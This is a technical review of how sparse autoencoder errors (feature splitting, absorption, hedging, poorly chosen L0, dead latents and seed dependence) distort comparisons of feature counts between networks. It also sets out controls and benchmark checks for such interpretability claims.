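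*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more positive result for a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. As sparsity approaches 1, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error if no two of them have a positive overlap and the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. They are the only solution if the number of latents equals the number of features.

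These conditions are strict. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, so the proof covers no more than two features per dimension. This excludes even the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions. Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, is also outside the proof, but it shows the expected trend: each latent responds to fewer features as sparsity rises. The uniqueness condition also requires choosing exactly the right dictionary size.

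Even with the right directions, an SAE can get the features' values wrong. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the first feature has its own dimension, and the second and third share another in opposite directions. If the three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two mostly cancel. The SAE's latents, with activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, rebuild this vector exactly, but the summed squared error in the feature values is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. The third feature seems absent even though the dictionary contains its exact direction. If the second and third features started occurring together more often after pruning, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had lost one of them.

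*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even if their number is unknown, under conditions that include nearly perpendicular feature directions. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data. A network may use a different set if it represents two properties separately even though one direction would fit the activations equally well.

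### What a pass supports on a large network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their data set as a lower-bound test. Its features are guaranteed to be directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. This reasoning holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other respects. Data with 20 features present in 100 dimensions may well be harder, so the SAEs that failed in Korznikov and colleagues' tests might still work on trained networks. The failures do prove that high explained variance does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the features. Korznikov and colleagues found further support for this in real language models, where SAEs with partly random components scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

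Passing a synthetic test shows that an SAE with particular settings can recover features with particular frequencies, overlaps and correlations. Applying that result to a large trained network assumes that the network's features have similar properties. The synthetic test cannot check this assumption, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they do not know how to set these properties to match a language model. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. A pass reaches the identification level for the synthetic features, but on its own it establishes none of the six for a feature of the trained network.

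Synthetic data are more useful for checking what a planned comparison could detect. For the ResNet-18 test, researchers could generate activations with 512 dimensions, then make a second data set with a known set of features removed and a third with every feature kept but some made rarer. They could then fit the planned TopK SAEs to all three. If F changed by similar amounts in the second and third, researchers could not use a fall in F between the real networks to distinguish pruning from a change in how often features occur.

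Synthetic data can also show how little rare features contribute to F. With the varied frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, F calculated from the 3,200 true features is about 880, and removing the rarer half lowers it only to about 840.

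## How sparse autoencoder errors distort a comparison

In that last example, F would fall by only about 5 per cent if a network stopped representing half of its features. Known SAE errors can change F by more than this. Errors that affect both networks equally mostly cancel in a comparison, but errors that affect one network more than the other can distort it. Adversarial training could easily make the errors unequal, because they depend on how many features a layer has, how common those features are and which of them occur together.

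### Splitting one feature among several latents

As a dictionary grows, several specialised latents often replace one general latent. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in a *Gemma Scope* SAE with about 16,000 latents, fitted to the language model Gemma 2 2B. Two latents split the feature "starts with the letter L" between them, one for upper case and one for lower case. To detect splitting, they predict a labelled property from the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on. They count the property as split if an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

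To see the effect on F, suppose that four latents share a layer's activity equally, so that F is 4. One of them then splits into two latents with half its activity each. The shares are now three quarters and two eighths:

H = 3 × ¼ ln 4 + 2 × ⅛ ln 8 = 1.56

F = exp(1.56) = 4.76

F has risen by 19 per cent with no change in the network. In general, splitting a latent with share p of the activity into r equal parts multiplies F by r^p. If latents with 10 per cent of the activity split in two in both networks, both values of F rise by 7 per cent and their ratio stays the same. But if the latents that split have 10 per cent of the activity in the standard network and 30 per cent in the robust one, the robust network's F rises by 23 per cent instead of 7, enough to hide a true fall of 13 per cent between the standard network and the robust one.

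There is some reason to expect an imbalance in this direction. Suppose each network's SAE has eight latents, and the standard network has eight equally active features, so F is 8. If the robust network keeps only four of those features, its SAE has four latents to spare. If the SAE then splits each remaining feature into two latents, F is 8 again, even though the robust network has half as many features.

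An SAE with spare latents can split a feature even when the feature has no finer structure in the network. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. In a trained network, Braun and colleagues found an SAE that used 593 latents for a single high-variance direction, although changing the network's activations along that direction had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An SAE trained end to end, to preserve the network's output, used two latents for the same direction.

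Researchers can refit the autoencoder with several dictionary sizes to check whether F is still rising as the dictionary grows. They can also add up the activities of latents that share a labelled property before calculating F, but this corrects only for the properties they labelled.

### Absorption of a general feature by a specific one

Feature absorption needs two features, one of which occurs only when the other does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could represent it with two active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. But it can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the first-letter latent inactive on that word.

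Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25 per cent of inputs and the others each on 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare features occur only when the common one did. The common feature's latent stopped activating whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two. This solution still allows perfect reconstruction, so the problem can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

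In Gemma 2 2B, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect if the latent's "starts with S" component had been removed beforehand.

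Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Average rates reached about 35 per cent. This figure covers only the first-letter task and depends on thresholds they set by hand. It is probably too low, because their measure misses cases where the general latent is weakly active or several latents absorb the feature together.

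Absorption can raise or lower F. In the four-feature example, it raises F from 2.93 to 3.29 because activity moves from the most active latent to a less active one, while L0 falls from 0.40 to 0.35. But F can fall if a general feature always occurs with one of two equally common specific features. If the latents for both specific features absorb the general one, the general latent never activates, and F falls from 2.83 to 2.

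The effect on single features is easier to predict. If the SAE for a robust classifier absorbs "fur" into latents for particular breeds, the general fur latent will be inactive on photographs of those breeds. A researcher would then conclude that the network no longer detects their fur. A probe trained on the activations can correct this mistake, because they still contain the fur direction.

### Hedging in a dictionary that is too small

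Using a smaller dictionary to avoid splitting and absorption causes a different error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) fitted an SAE with a single latent to data with two perpendicular features. The first feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and the second in a fifth of those inputs and no others. The latent should have pointed along the first feature alone, but it also had a component along the second, about a quarter as large as its component along the first.

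This mixing lowers reconstruction error. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and there are no offsets, the expected squared error is 0.050 for a latent with no component of the second feature and 0.038 for the best mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, since the latent is active on the same inputs either way. The latent learned a negative component of the second feature when the two features tended not to occur together, and no component of it when they were independent.

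Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. If the old latents had mixed in features that now have their own latents, the extra training should remove those components. On Gemma 2 2B, they found much more hedging in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but the largest, with 65,536, still had some. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute mainly used to link them.

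A dictionary that is too small can hide pruning, because F can't exceed the number of latents. If a standard network has 10,000 features and a robust one has 6,000, both could fill a dictionary of 4,096 and give similar values of F. The ResNet-18 test uses a dictionary of this size. The ResNet-18 layer is much narrower than Gemma's and may hold fewer features, but nobody knows in advance whether it does.

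Hedging can also make separate features look merged. Shi and colleagues point out that a mixed latent isn't always a mistake, because networks merge correlated features too. A probe on the same layer can help distinguish the two cases. If only the SAE has merged fur and ears, a probe can tell fur alone from ears alone at the same strength, but no probe can do this if the network stores only their sum.

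Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so no dictionary size can remove both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first few latents act as a very small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues propose giving these inner levels less weight in the loss, so that the two errors partly cancel. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, with ten seeds per setting, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three measures. Heavier inner levels did better on another measure, which should capture much the same property as one of the three, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every feature.

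### Too few or too many active latents

Even with one latent for every feature, an SAE learns the wrong directions if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 perpendicular, correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. The mixing again lowered the error, from 4.88 with the true directions at the same L0 to 2.73. They prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct answer moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8.

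With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, though many latents stayed correct. Starting with L0 too high is easier to fix than starting with it too low. The SAE found the right features when L0 was lowered to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11.

The features in this experiment were perpendicular, so anyone measuring the angles between the mixed latents would report interference in a layer that has none. Suppose that a typical input activates 40 features in a standard network and 20 in a robust one. At k = 32, L0 is too low for the standard network and too high for the robust one. If the mixing is worse when L0 is too low, as it was in the toy model, the standard network will seem to have more interference. The pruning hypothesis predicts the same result, but here the SAE settings would cause it.

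Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable L0 by calculating the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents. In the toy model, this average is lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also best predicted labelled properties at roughly that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, because the average for one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range of L0.

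One value probably doesn't suit every feature, either. In Gemma 2 2B, *A is for Absorption* reports the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. To compare two networks, researchers should plot the cosine curve for each. If the sharp rise begins at different values, the same k doesn't suit both networks equally well.

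### Rare latents near the cut-off

Raising k doesn't fully solve the problem for TopK SAEs, because it makes rare latents more likely to drop out when someone rewords a sentence. Huang and colleagues trace this to the cut-off between the kth score and the next one. In GPT-2, the gap between them was below 0.01 on 10 per cent of examples at k = 32 and on 54 per cent at k = 128. When scores are this close, a small change in the activations can reorder the latents. Of the active latents nearest the cut-off, 94 per cent dropped out on a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest from it. One latent fell from 128th to 155th, although the meaning of the sentence had not changed.

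A rare feature could therefore seem to vanish from one network only because its latent competes with more latents near the cut-off. Checking the latent's score before the cut-off is applied, as well as whether the latent is active, would reveal this.

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the SAE by adding a training term to keep a sentence's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On GPT-2 sentences not used to tune the method, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 47 to 56 per cent, with almost no change in error. The gain was 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B, and there was no gain on Gemma 2 9B. The added term and the test both use activations averaged over a whole sentence, whereas the rest of the SAE's training uses single tokens. The gain may therefore be smaller for latents studied token by token.

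### Dead latents

A dictionary is effectively smaller if many of its latents are never active. On Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues found 76 per cent of latents alive in a dictionary of 16,384 and 52 per cent in one of 65,536. The second dictionary was four times as large but had only 2.7 times as many live latents.

If one network's SAE has more dead latents, it will have fewer live latents and probably a lower F, so the network will appear to have fewer features. Its reconstruction error will also be higher, which researchers who use error as a proxy would read as more superposition. When F and error suggest opposite conclusions about superposition, the share of dead latents is one of the first things to check.

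Gao and colleagues kept most latents alive on GPT-4, but reviving latents may not help a comparison if they died because the network has fewer features. The revived latents may just split the features it does have. Fixing other errors can also kill latents. When Huang and colleagues tried to widen the gap at the cut-off on every input, the share of live latents fell from 97 to 73 per cent and the error quadrupled.

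### What the dictionary leaves out

Every SAE for a large network leaves part of the activations unexplained. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues tested whether this part, the SAE's error, has any structure, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A linear function of the activations predicted the error vector with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE, and the squared size of the error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. This structure need not consist of missing features, because a dense component of the activations could also be predicted this way.

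Larger dictionaries failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. At a fixed L0, adding latents shrank the predictable part of the error but left the rest about the same. A second SAE fitted to the error still left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59 per cent in the rest.

A feature in the unexplained part has no latent, so F misses it. If the SAE explains less of the robust network, that network can seem to have lost features that it still represents, while the higher error suggests that it has gained some. The unexplained part can also affect behaviour. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the SAE errors from the residual stream severely disrupted their model. Before claiming that a feature is gone, researchers should run a probe on the full activations. If the probe finds the feature, a second probe on the error alone can help show whether the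 SAE left it out.

### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

The errors so far can occur in a single fit, but refitting from another seed can also change the latents. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) for this finding, whereas Leask and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in GPT-2. In two dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained from different seeds, 94 per cent of the latents in the first had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the second. The two papers may disagree partly because Leask and colleagues let several latents share one match, whereas Paulo and Belrose matched them one to one and also compared the encoders.

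Even 94 per cent agreement between two fits to the same network would distort a comparison. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the other 6 per cent is about 250. A researcher who thought the fits came from different networks would count these as lost features, and might count a similar number as gained. The number of lost features has to exceed this baseline to support a claim that features were lost.

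Leask and colleagues also question whether latents are canonical units, that is, unique, complete and indivisible. They added to a small GPT-2 dictionary all the latents from a larger one that resembled nothing in it. This reduced the small dictionary's error by about 10 per cent, so it had been incomplete. They then fitted another SAE to the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It explained 55 per cent of their variance with about four active units per direction, which suggests that many latents are combinations. In an example from related work, a latent for Einstein divides into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Latent counts from dictionaries of different sizes may therefore include different kinds of thing.

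More training data only partly helps. Ghosh and colleagues compared a BatchTopK SAE fitted to 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B with one fitted to 500 million. For 83 per cent of the first SAE's latents, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart in the second, but fewer than a third were close matches. For an ordinary ReLU SAE fitted to 50 million tokens, 47 per cent were close matches. Moderate matches can be misleading. In one such pair, the first latent responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Scores for how useful the latents were, such as how well one latent predicts a labelled concept, mostly levelled off early or varied without a clear trend. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that another run would produce the same latents.

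Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues report, offer a partial explanation. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, but their directions were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. For example, two SAEs might each cover the same plane with a pair of perpendicular latents, with one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. No latent in one pair would have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any latent in the other, even though both pairs span the same plane.

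Researchers can therefore compare subspaces as well as single latents, and use several seeds. Keeping only the stable latents is riskier, because the unstable ones are mostly rare, and rare latents matter most in a study of pruning. Some proposed fixes for instability also need checking. Archetypal SAEs, which constrain the latent directions, seemed very stable across runs, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the stability came from starting every run with the same dictionary. When the runs started independently, the constraint gave no advantage in their tests.

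Comparing raw activations would avoid the SAE but has a worse problem, because standard similarity scores depend on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two networks store the same n features along independent random directions in m dimensions, their expected similarity is about m/(m + n), or 0.1 with nine features per dimension. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than this if they store fewer features per dimension. In the paper's simulations, SAEs restored part of the lost similarity.

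The table shows how each error biases a comparison when it is worse in one network than in the other.

| Error | Symptom | Direction of bias in the network with more of it | Remedy and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | F keeps rising as the dictionary grows; several latents share one property | Features seem gained; can hide pruning | Refit at several sizes; combine latents for labelled properties |
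| Absorption | A general latent is inactive on cases that a probe detects | General features seem lost; F can rise or fall | Probes; Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption but increase hedging |
| Hedging | Old latents change direction when new ones join the dictionary | Separate features seem merged; a full dictionary hides gains and losses | Larger dictionary; reweighted Matryoshka levels, which did better on some measures in Gemma 2 2B but not all |
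| L0 too low | Latents overlap more as L0 falls | Interference seems higher | Raise L0 until the overlap stops falling; this agreed with probing results in two small language models |
| Crowded cut-off | Many scores lie just above or below the cut-off | Rare features seem lost | Lower k; check scores before the cut-off; extra ranking term, which helped on GPT-2 but not on Gemma 2 9B |
| Dead latents | Low live share; F and error disagree | Features seem lost by F or live count, gained by error | Better encoder start and extra loss, with 7 per cent dead on GPT-4 |
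| Unexplained activation | Low explained variance; large errors on the same inputs at every dictionary size | Features seem lost by F, gained by error | Probes on the activations and on the error; a second SAE recovers less than half |
| Seed dependence | Refitting to the same network gives different latents | Features seem both lost and gained | Several seeds; comparison of subspaces; more data, which helps only partly |

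## Controls when the true features are unknown

Refitting an SAE with other seeds, sizes and values of L0 exposes many of its errors, but it cannot show that the latents match anything in the network, because an SAE could give the same F in every refit even if the layer had no sparse features. Researchers therefore need controls, which are data, networks or SAEs that lack the phenomenon in question but share whatever else could produce the same statistics. For example, if F is 10 per cent lower in a robust network than in a standard one, but is also 10 per cent lower in a control with no features to prune, the difference is not evidence of pruning.

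### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They reasoned that if the usual scores show whether an SAE has learned the network's features, an SAE that can't learn them should score much worse. They built three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: the latent directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the latent directions start out random, and training can move each one only as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
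- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights are random and fixed, which largely settles which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table gives scores for the BatchTopK versions at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

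| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing scores measure how accurately a probe detects a labelled property, such as a text's language or topic, from the one or five latents that best distinguish it. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing transfers latent values from one input to another. For example, if values from "Tokyo" are transferred to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

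Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. One copy of GPT-4o-mini described each latent, and another used the description to predict which of 100 text passages activated it. The baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. On probing, the baselines scored 0.69 and trained SAEs 0.72, and on causal editing they scored 0.73 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues concluded from these results that the baselines match trained SAEs.

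The word "match" is somewhat too strong, because the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines equals the trained SAE on every test. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they explained more variance in all 30.

The causal-editing result also depends on the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is not very random. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in the layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but it can still learn a good deal about one. With fully random directions, the causal-editing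 score was only 0.55. Shi and colleagues add that the test was uninformative at the other two layers, where every SAE scored about 0.5.

Still, the baselines show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that latent directions match features, but they don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a more specific test by Makelov and colleagues, in which researchers edit a few latents in GPT-2 small to change which of two people it names at the end of a sentence. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

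Researchers could also use the Frozen Decoder to check a feature count, by fitting it to both the robust and the standard network. If F falls as much with random directions as with learned ones, the fall doesn't depend on the latents having found features.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues instead randomised the network, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. They also tested the models as they were before training. For a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred,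 so the input carried no consistent information.

They fitted TopK SAEs with 32 active latents to each version and had a 70-billion-parameter language model describe 100 latents per SAE. The same model then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions and were close to chance with random embeddings. The trained and randomised networks were also closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the random-embedding control.

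Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised networks when they calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised networks, it stayed low because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. These latents are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores.

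The result doesn't hold for every network. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer. Shi and colleagues also report a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs fitted to a transformer trained on lists of chess moves scored 0.48 for detecting properties of the board and 0.85 for reconstructing it. SAEs fitted to a random transformer scored 0.11 and 0.01. A random network can preserve the identity of its input token, but it would have to compute the board position from the moves.

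A random transformer is a good control for learned features but a poor one for superposition. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which the smallest model represents in 512 dimensions. Even with random weights, each token has its own direction, and only one token is present at each position, so an untrained layer can hold more recoverable properties than it has dimensions. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify such structure in the input, but they do not determine which.

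### Surrogate data, principal components and noise

To test whether the spread of variance alone explains a result, researchers can replace the activations with Gaussian data, random vectors that follow a bell curve. They calculate the layer's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then generate

g = μ + Σ^½ ε,

where ε is a list of independent bell-curve values with variance 1. These vectors have the same mean, variances and correlations as the real activations, but no sparse features. The researchers then fit the planned SAE to them.

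Suppose F is 1,000 in the standard network and 900 in the robust one, and 2,000 and 1,800 in their respective Gaussian surrogates. F falls by 10 per cent in both pairs, so a change in covariance could explain the whole difference between the networks. Pruning could still have occurred, because removing features can itself change the covariance, but F would provide no evidence of it beyond that change. If F were instead 2,000 in both surrogates, covariance could not explain the fall between the networks.

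Shuffled activations test whether the neurons' individual distributions are enough to produce the statistics. The researcher randomly reorders each neuron's values across the inputs, independently of the other neurons. This preserves each neuron's distribution but removes all relationships between neurons. The control matters for the ResNet-18 test because the last stage ends in a ReLU, so its 512 neurons can be sparse on their own. After shuffling, one latent per neuron would be enough to describe the layer, and F would be at most 512. If the fitted SAE still gives an F well above 512, a similar value on the real activations does not show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

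Shuffling labels is a similar control for a named feature. If half of 200 photographs contain fur and each of 4,096 latents is active on a random half of the photographs, the best latent will match the fur labels on about 63 per cent of them by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the latent using one set of examples and test it on another.

Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, show how much a few dense directions can reconstruct. For a fair comparison, the SAE's average number of active latents (L0) should equal the number of components. If 32 components reconstruct the robust network's activations as well as an SAE with 32 active latents does, the SAE's low error doesn't require sparse features.

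However, an SAE that does better than principal components hasn't necessarily found features. In the earlier example of a featureless layer with equal variance in 128 directions, the SAE left 28 per cent of the variance unexplained, whereas 32 principal components would leave 75 per cent. The SAE did better only because it can use different directions for each input, so researchers need the Gaussian control as well.

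Attacks on a network require a different control, because any unfamiliar image might activate more latents, as the altered images did in Gorton and Lewis's experiment. Researchers can test this by adding random noise of the same size as the attack. However, this noise will usually change the activations much less than the attack does, and L0 may stay low for that reason alone. An attacker chooses the direction to which the network is most sensitive, while random noise in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, has only about 1/388 of its length along any one direction. A second control should therefore increase the noise until it changes the activations as much as the attack does.

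Each of these controls needs as many network and SAE seeds as the main test. Otherwise, one unusual surrogate could create a spurious difference or hide a real one.

### Testing whether the network uses a latent

A causal test changes a latent's activity and measures the effect on the network's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a procedure that leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If latent i has activity zᵢ and direction dᵢ, setting its activity to α changes the activation vector to

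h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Ablation sets α to zero, and steering sets it to a large value. The rest of the network then runs on h′ as usual.

The two tests can give different results when the latent is inactive. In that case zᵢ is zero, so ablation changes nothing, but steering still moves the activations along dᵢ. Bal found this in his toy model for five pairs of features stored in opposite directions. Ablating the matched latent had no effect on one feature of each pair, yet steering through the same latent changed that feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others. A latent that steers a feature therefore may not detect it, and the network may still use a feature even if ablating the matched latent has no effect.

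A latent can also have a clear description but little effect on the network's behaviour, because later layers may not respond to its direction. In a transformer with random weights, a latent may respond reliably to one token, but the network cannot use it to predict text sensibly.

Trained networks provide examples too. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split each concept's vector into two parts. The first part combined directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and it contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. A latent in the remainder could therefore follow the concept well but have little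 effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues used private models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

A latent's effect on the model's output often matches its description. Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents in Gemma 2 9B by how well they matched the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and found them surprisingly effective at steering text towards those topics.

Causal tests need their own controls, because any large enough change can disrupt a network. The simplest control is to change the activations by the same amount in a random direction. Ablating other latents that are about equally active is a stricter control, because their directions also occur in the network's normal activations. If both controls affect the behaviour as much as the latent being tested does, the test shows only that the network is sensitive to damage.

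### Do SAEs beat simple probes?

If SAEs found the features a network uses, their latents should be useful for detecting those features. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, tested this in four settings: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In all four, probes on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They did better on some datasets, but combining them with ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

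Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar negative results in March 2025, on a safety-relevant detection task, and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is less pessimistic about the long term. It accepts that some future form of SAE may prove useful, but warns against treating that hope as evidence that current SAEs work well.

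*Steering LLMs?* responds to a different negative result. Wu and colleagues (2025) had found in their benchmark AxBench that SAEs steered language models worse than simple alternatives did. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAEs did worse partly because Wu and colleagues chose latents by their automatic descriptions. They matched latents to labelled posts instead and tuned the steering strength for each latent. AxBench scores a response for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and a zero on any of these makes the total zero. With the new labels, SAEs came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, but still did worse than telling the model what to write about.

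This answers part of Wu and colleagues' criticism, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat probes at detection. The new method needs labelled examples, as a probe does. It also keeps only the best matches between latents and labels, so it shows that good latents exist for some concepts, not that one can be found for any concept a researcher chooses.

In tests of toy-model findings, the dispute matters mostly for named features. A probe can use labels, so it should be the reference for whether a layer represents a named feature such as fur. In the chess experiment, linear probes scored 0.98 at detecting board properties, while the SAE scored 0.48. But probes cannot replace an SAE for counting features, because they only find properties that someone has thought to label.

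### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many of these comparisons use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin computed its scores five times on the same *Gemma Scope* SAE. The spread between runs ranged from 0.2 per cent of the average score on the most consistent tests to 39 per cent on the noisiest. For probing with one latent, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their Frozen Decoder is 0.03, which is below that threshold, although averaging over three seeds reduces the noise.

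Two of the scores did so badly that Chanin recommends not using them. Both remove selected latents and measure the effect on probes. One, spurious correlation removal, is meant to show whether an SAE can separate two properties that occur together, such as a person's profession and gender. On synthetic data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on it than an oracle made from the true features. The other, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true directions. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer.

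Probing scores did better, especially in a version that uses 113 datasets. On synthetic data, they were generally higher for SAEs that recovered more of the true directions. But with 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, though average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with nearly perfect probing scores can therefore differ widely in how well they recover the true directions.

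Small differences between SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that exceeded chance variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

A score with little noise can still be a poor test of an SAE. The main causal-editing score hardly varied between runs, yet an SAE with nearly random directions can match a trained one on it. Chanin could not check this score or interpretability against true features, because both need real language, where the true features are unknown.

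### Minimum controls

A claim that two networks have different numbers of features needs at least these controls:

1. Several pairs of networks and several SAEs per network, with the same number of SAE seeds for each control.
2. Gaussian data with each network's mean and covariance. The proportional difference in F has to be larger on the real activations than on these data.
3. SAEs with fixed random directions. The difference has to be larger with learned directions.
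4. Principal components, with their explained variance reported next to the SAE's at the same L0.
5. Networks with random weights, to show how much of F comes from the architecture and the inputs.

For the ResNet-18s, these controls would raise the number of SAEs from 30 to 105. The Gaussian data and the random directions would add 30 each, and the five sets of starting weights would add 15. A claim that a layer has more features than dimensions should also be tested against shuffled activations.

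A claim about a named feature, such as fur, needs a different set:

1. A probe on the full activations of both networks, tested on examples that played no part in training it or in choosing a latent.
2. The same search for a latent with shuffled labels, in an SAE with random directions, and in a network with random weights.
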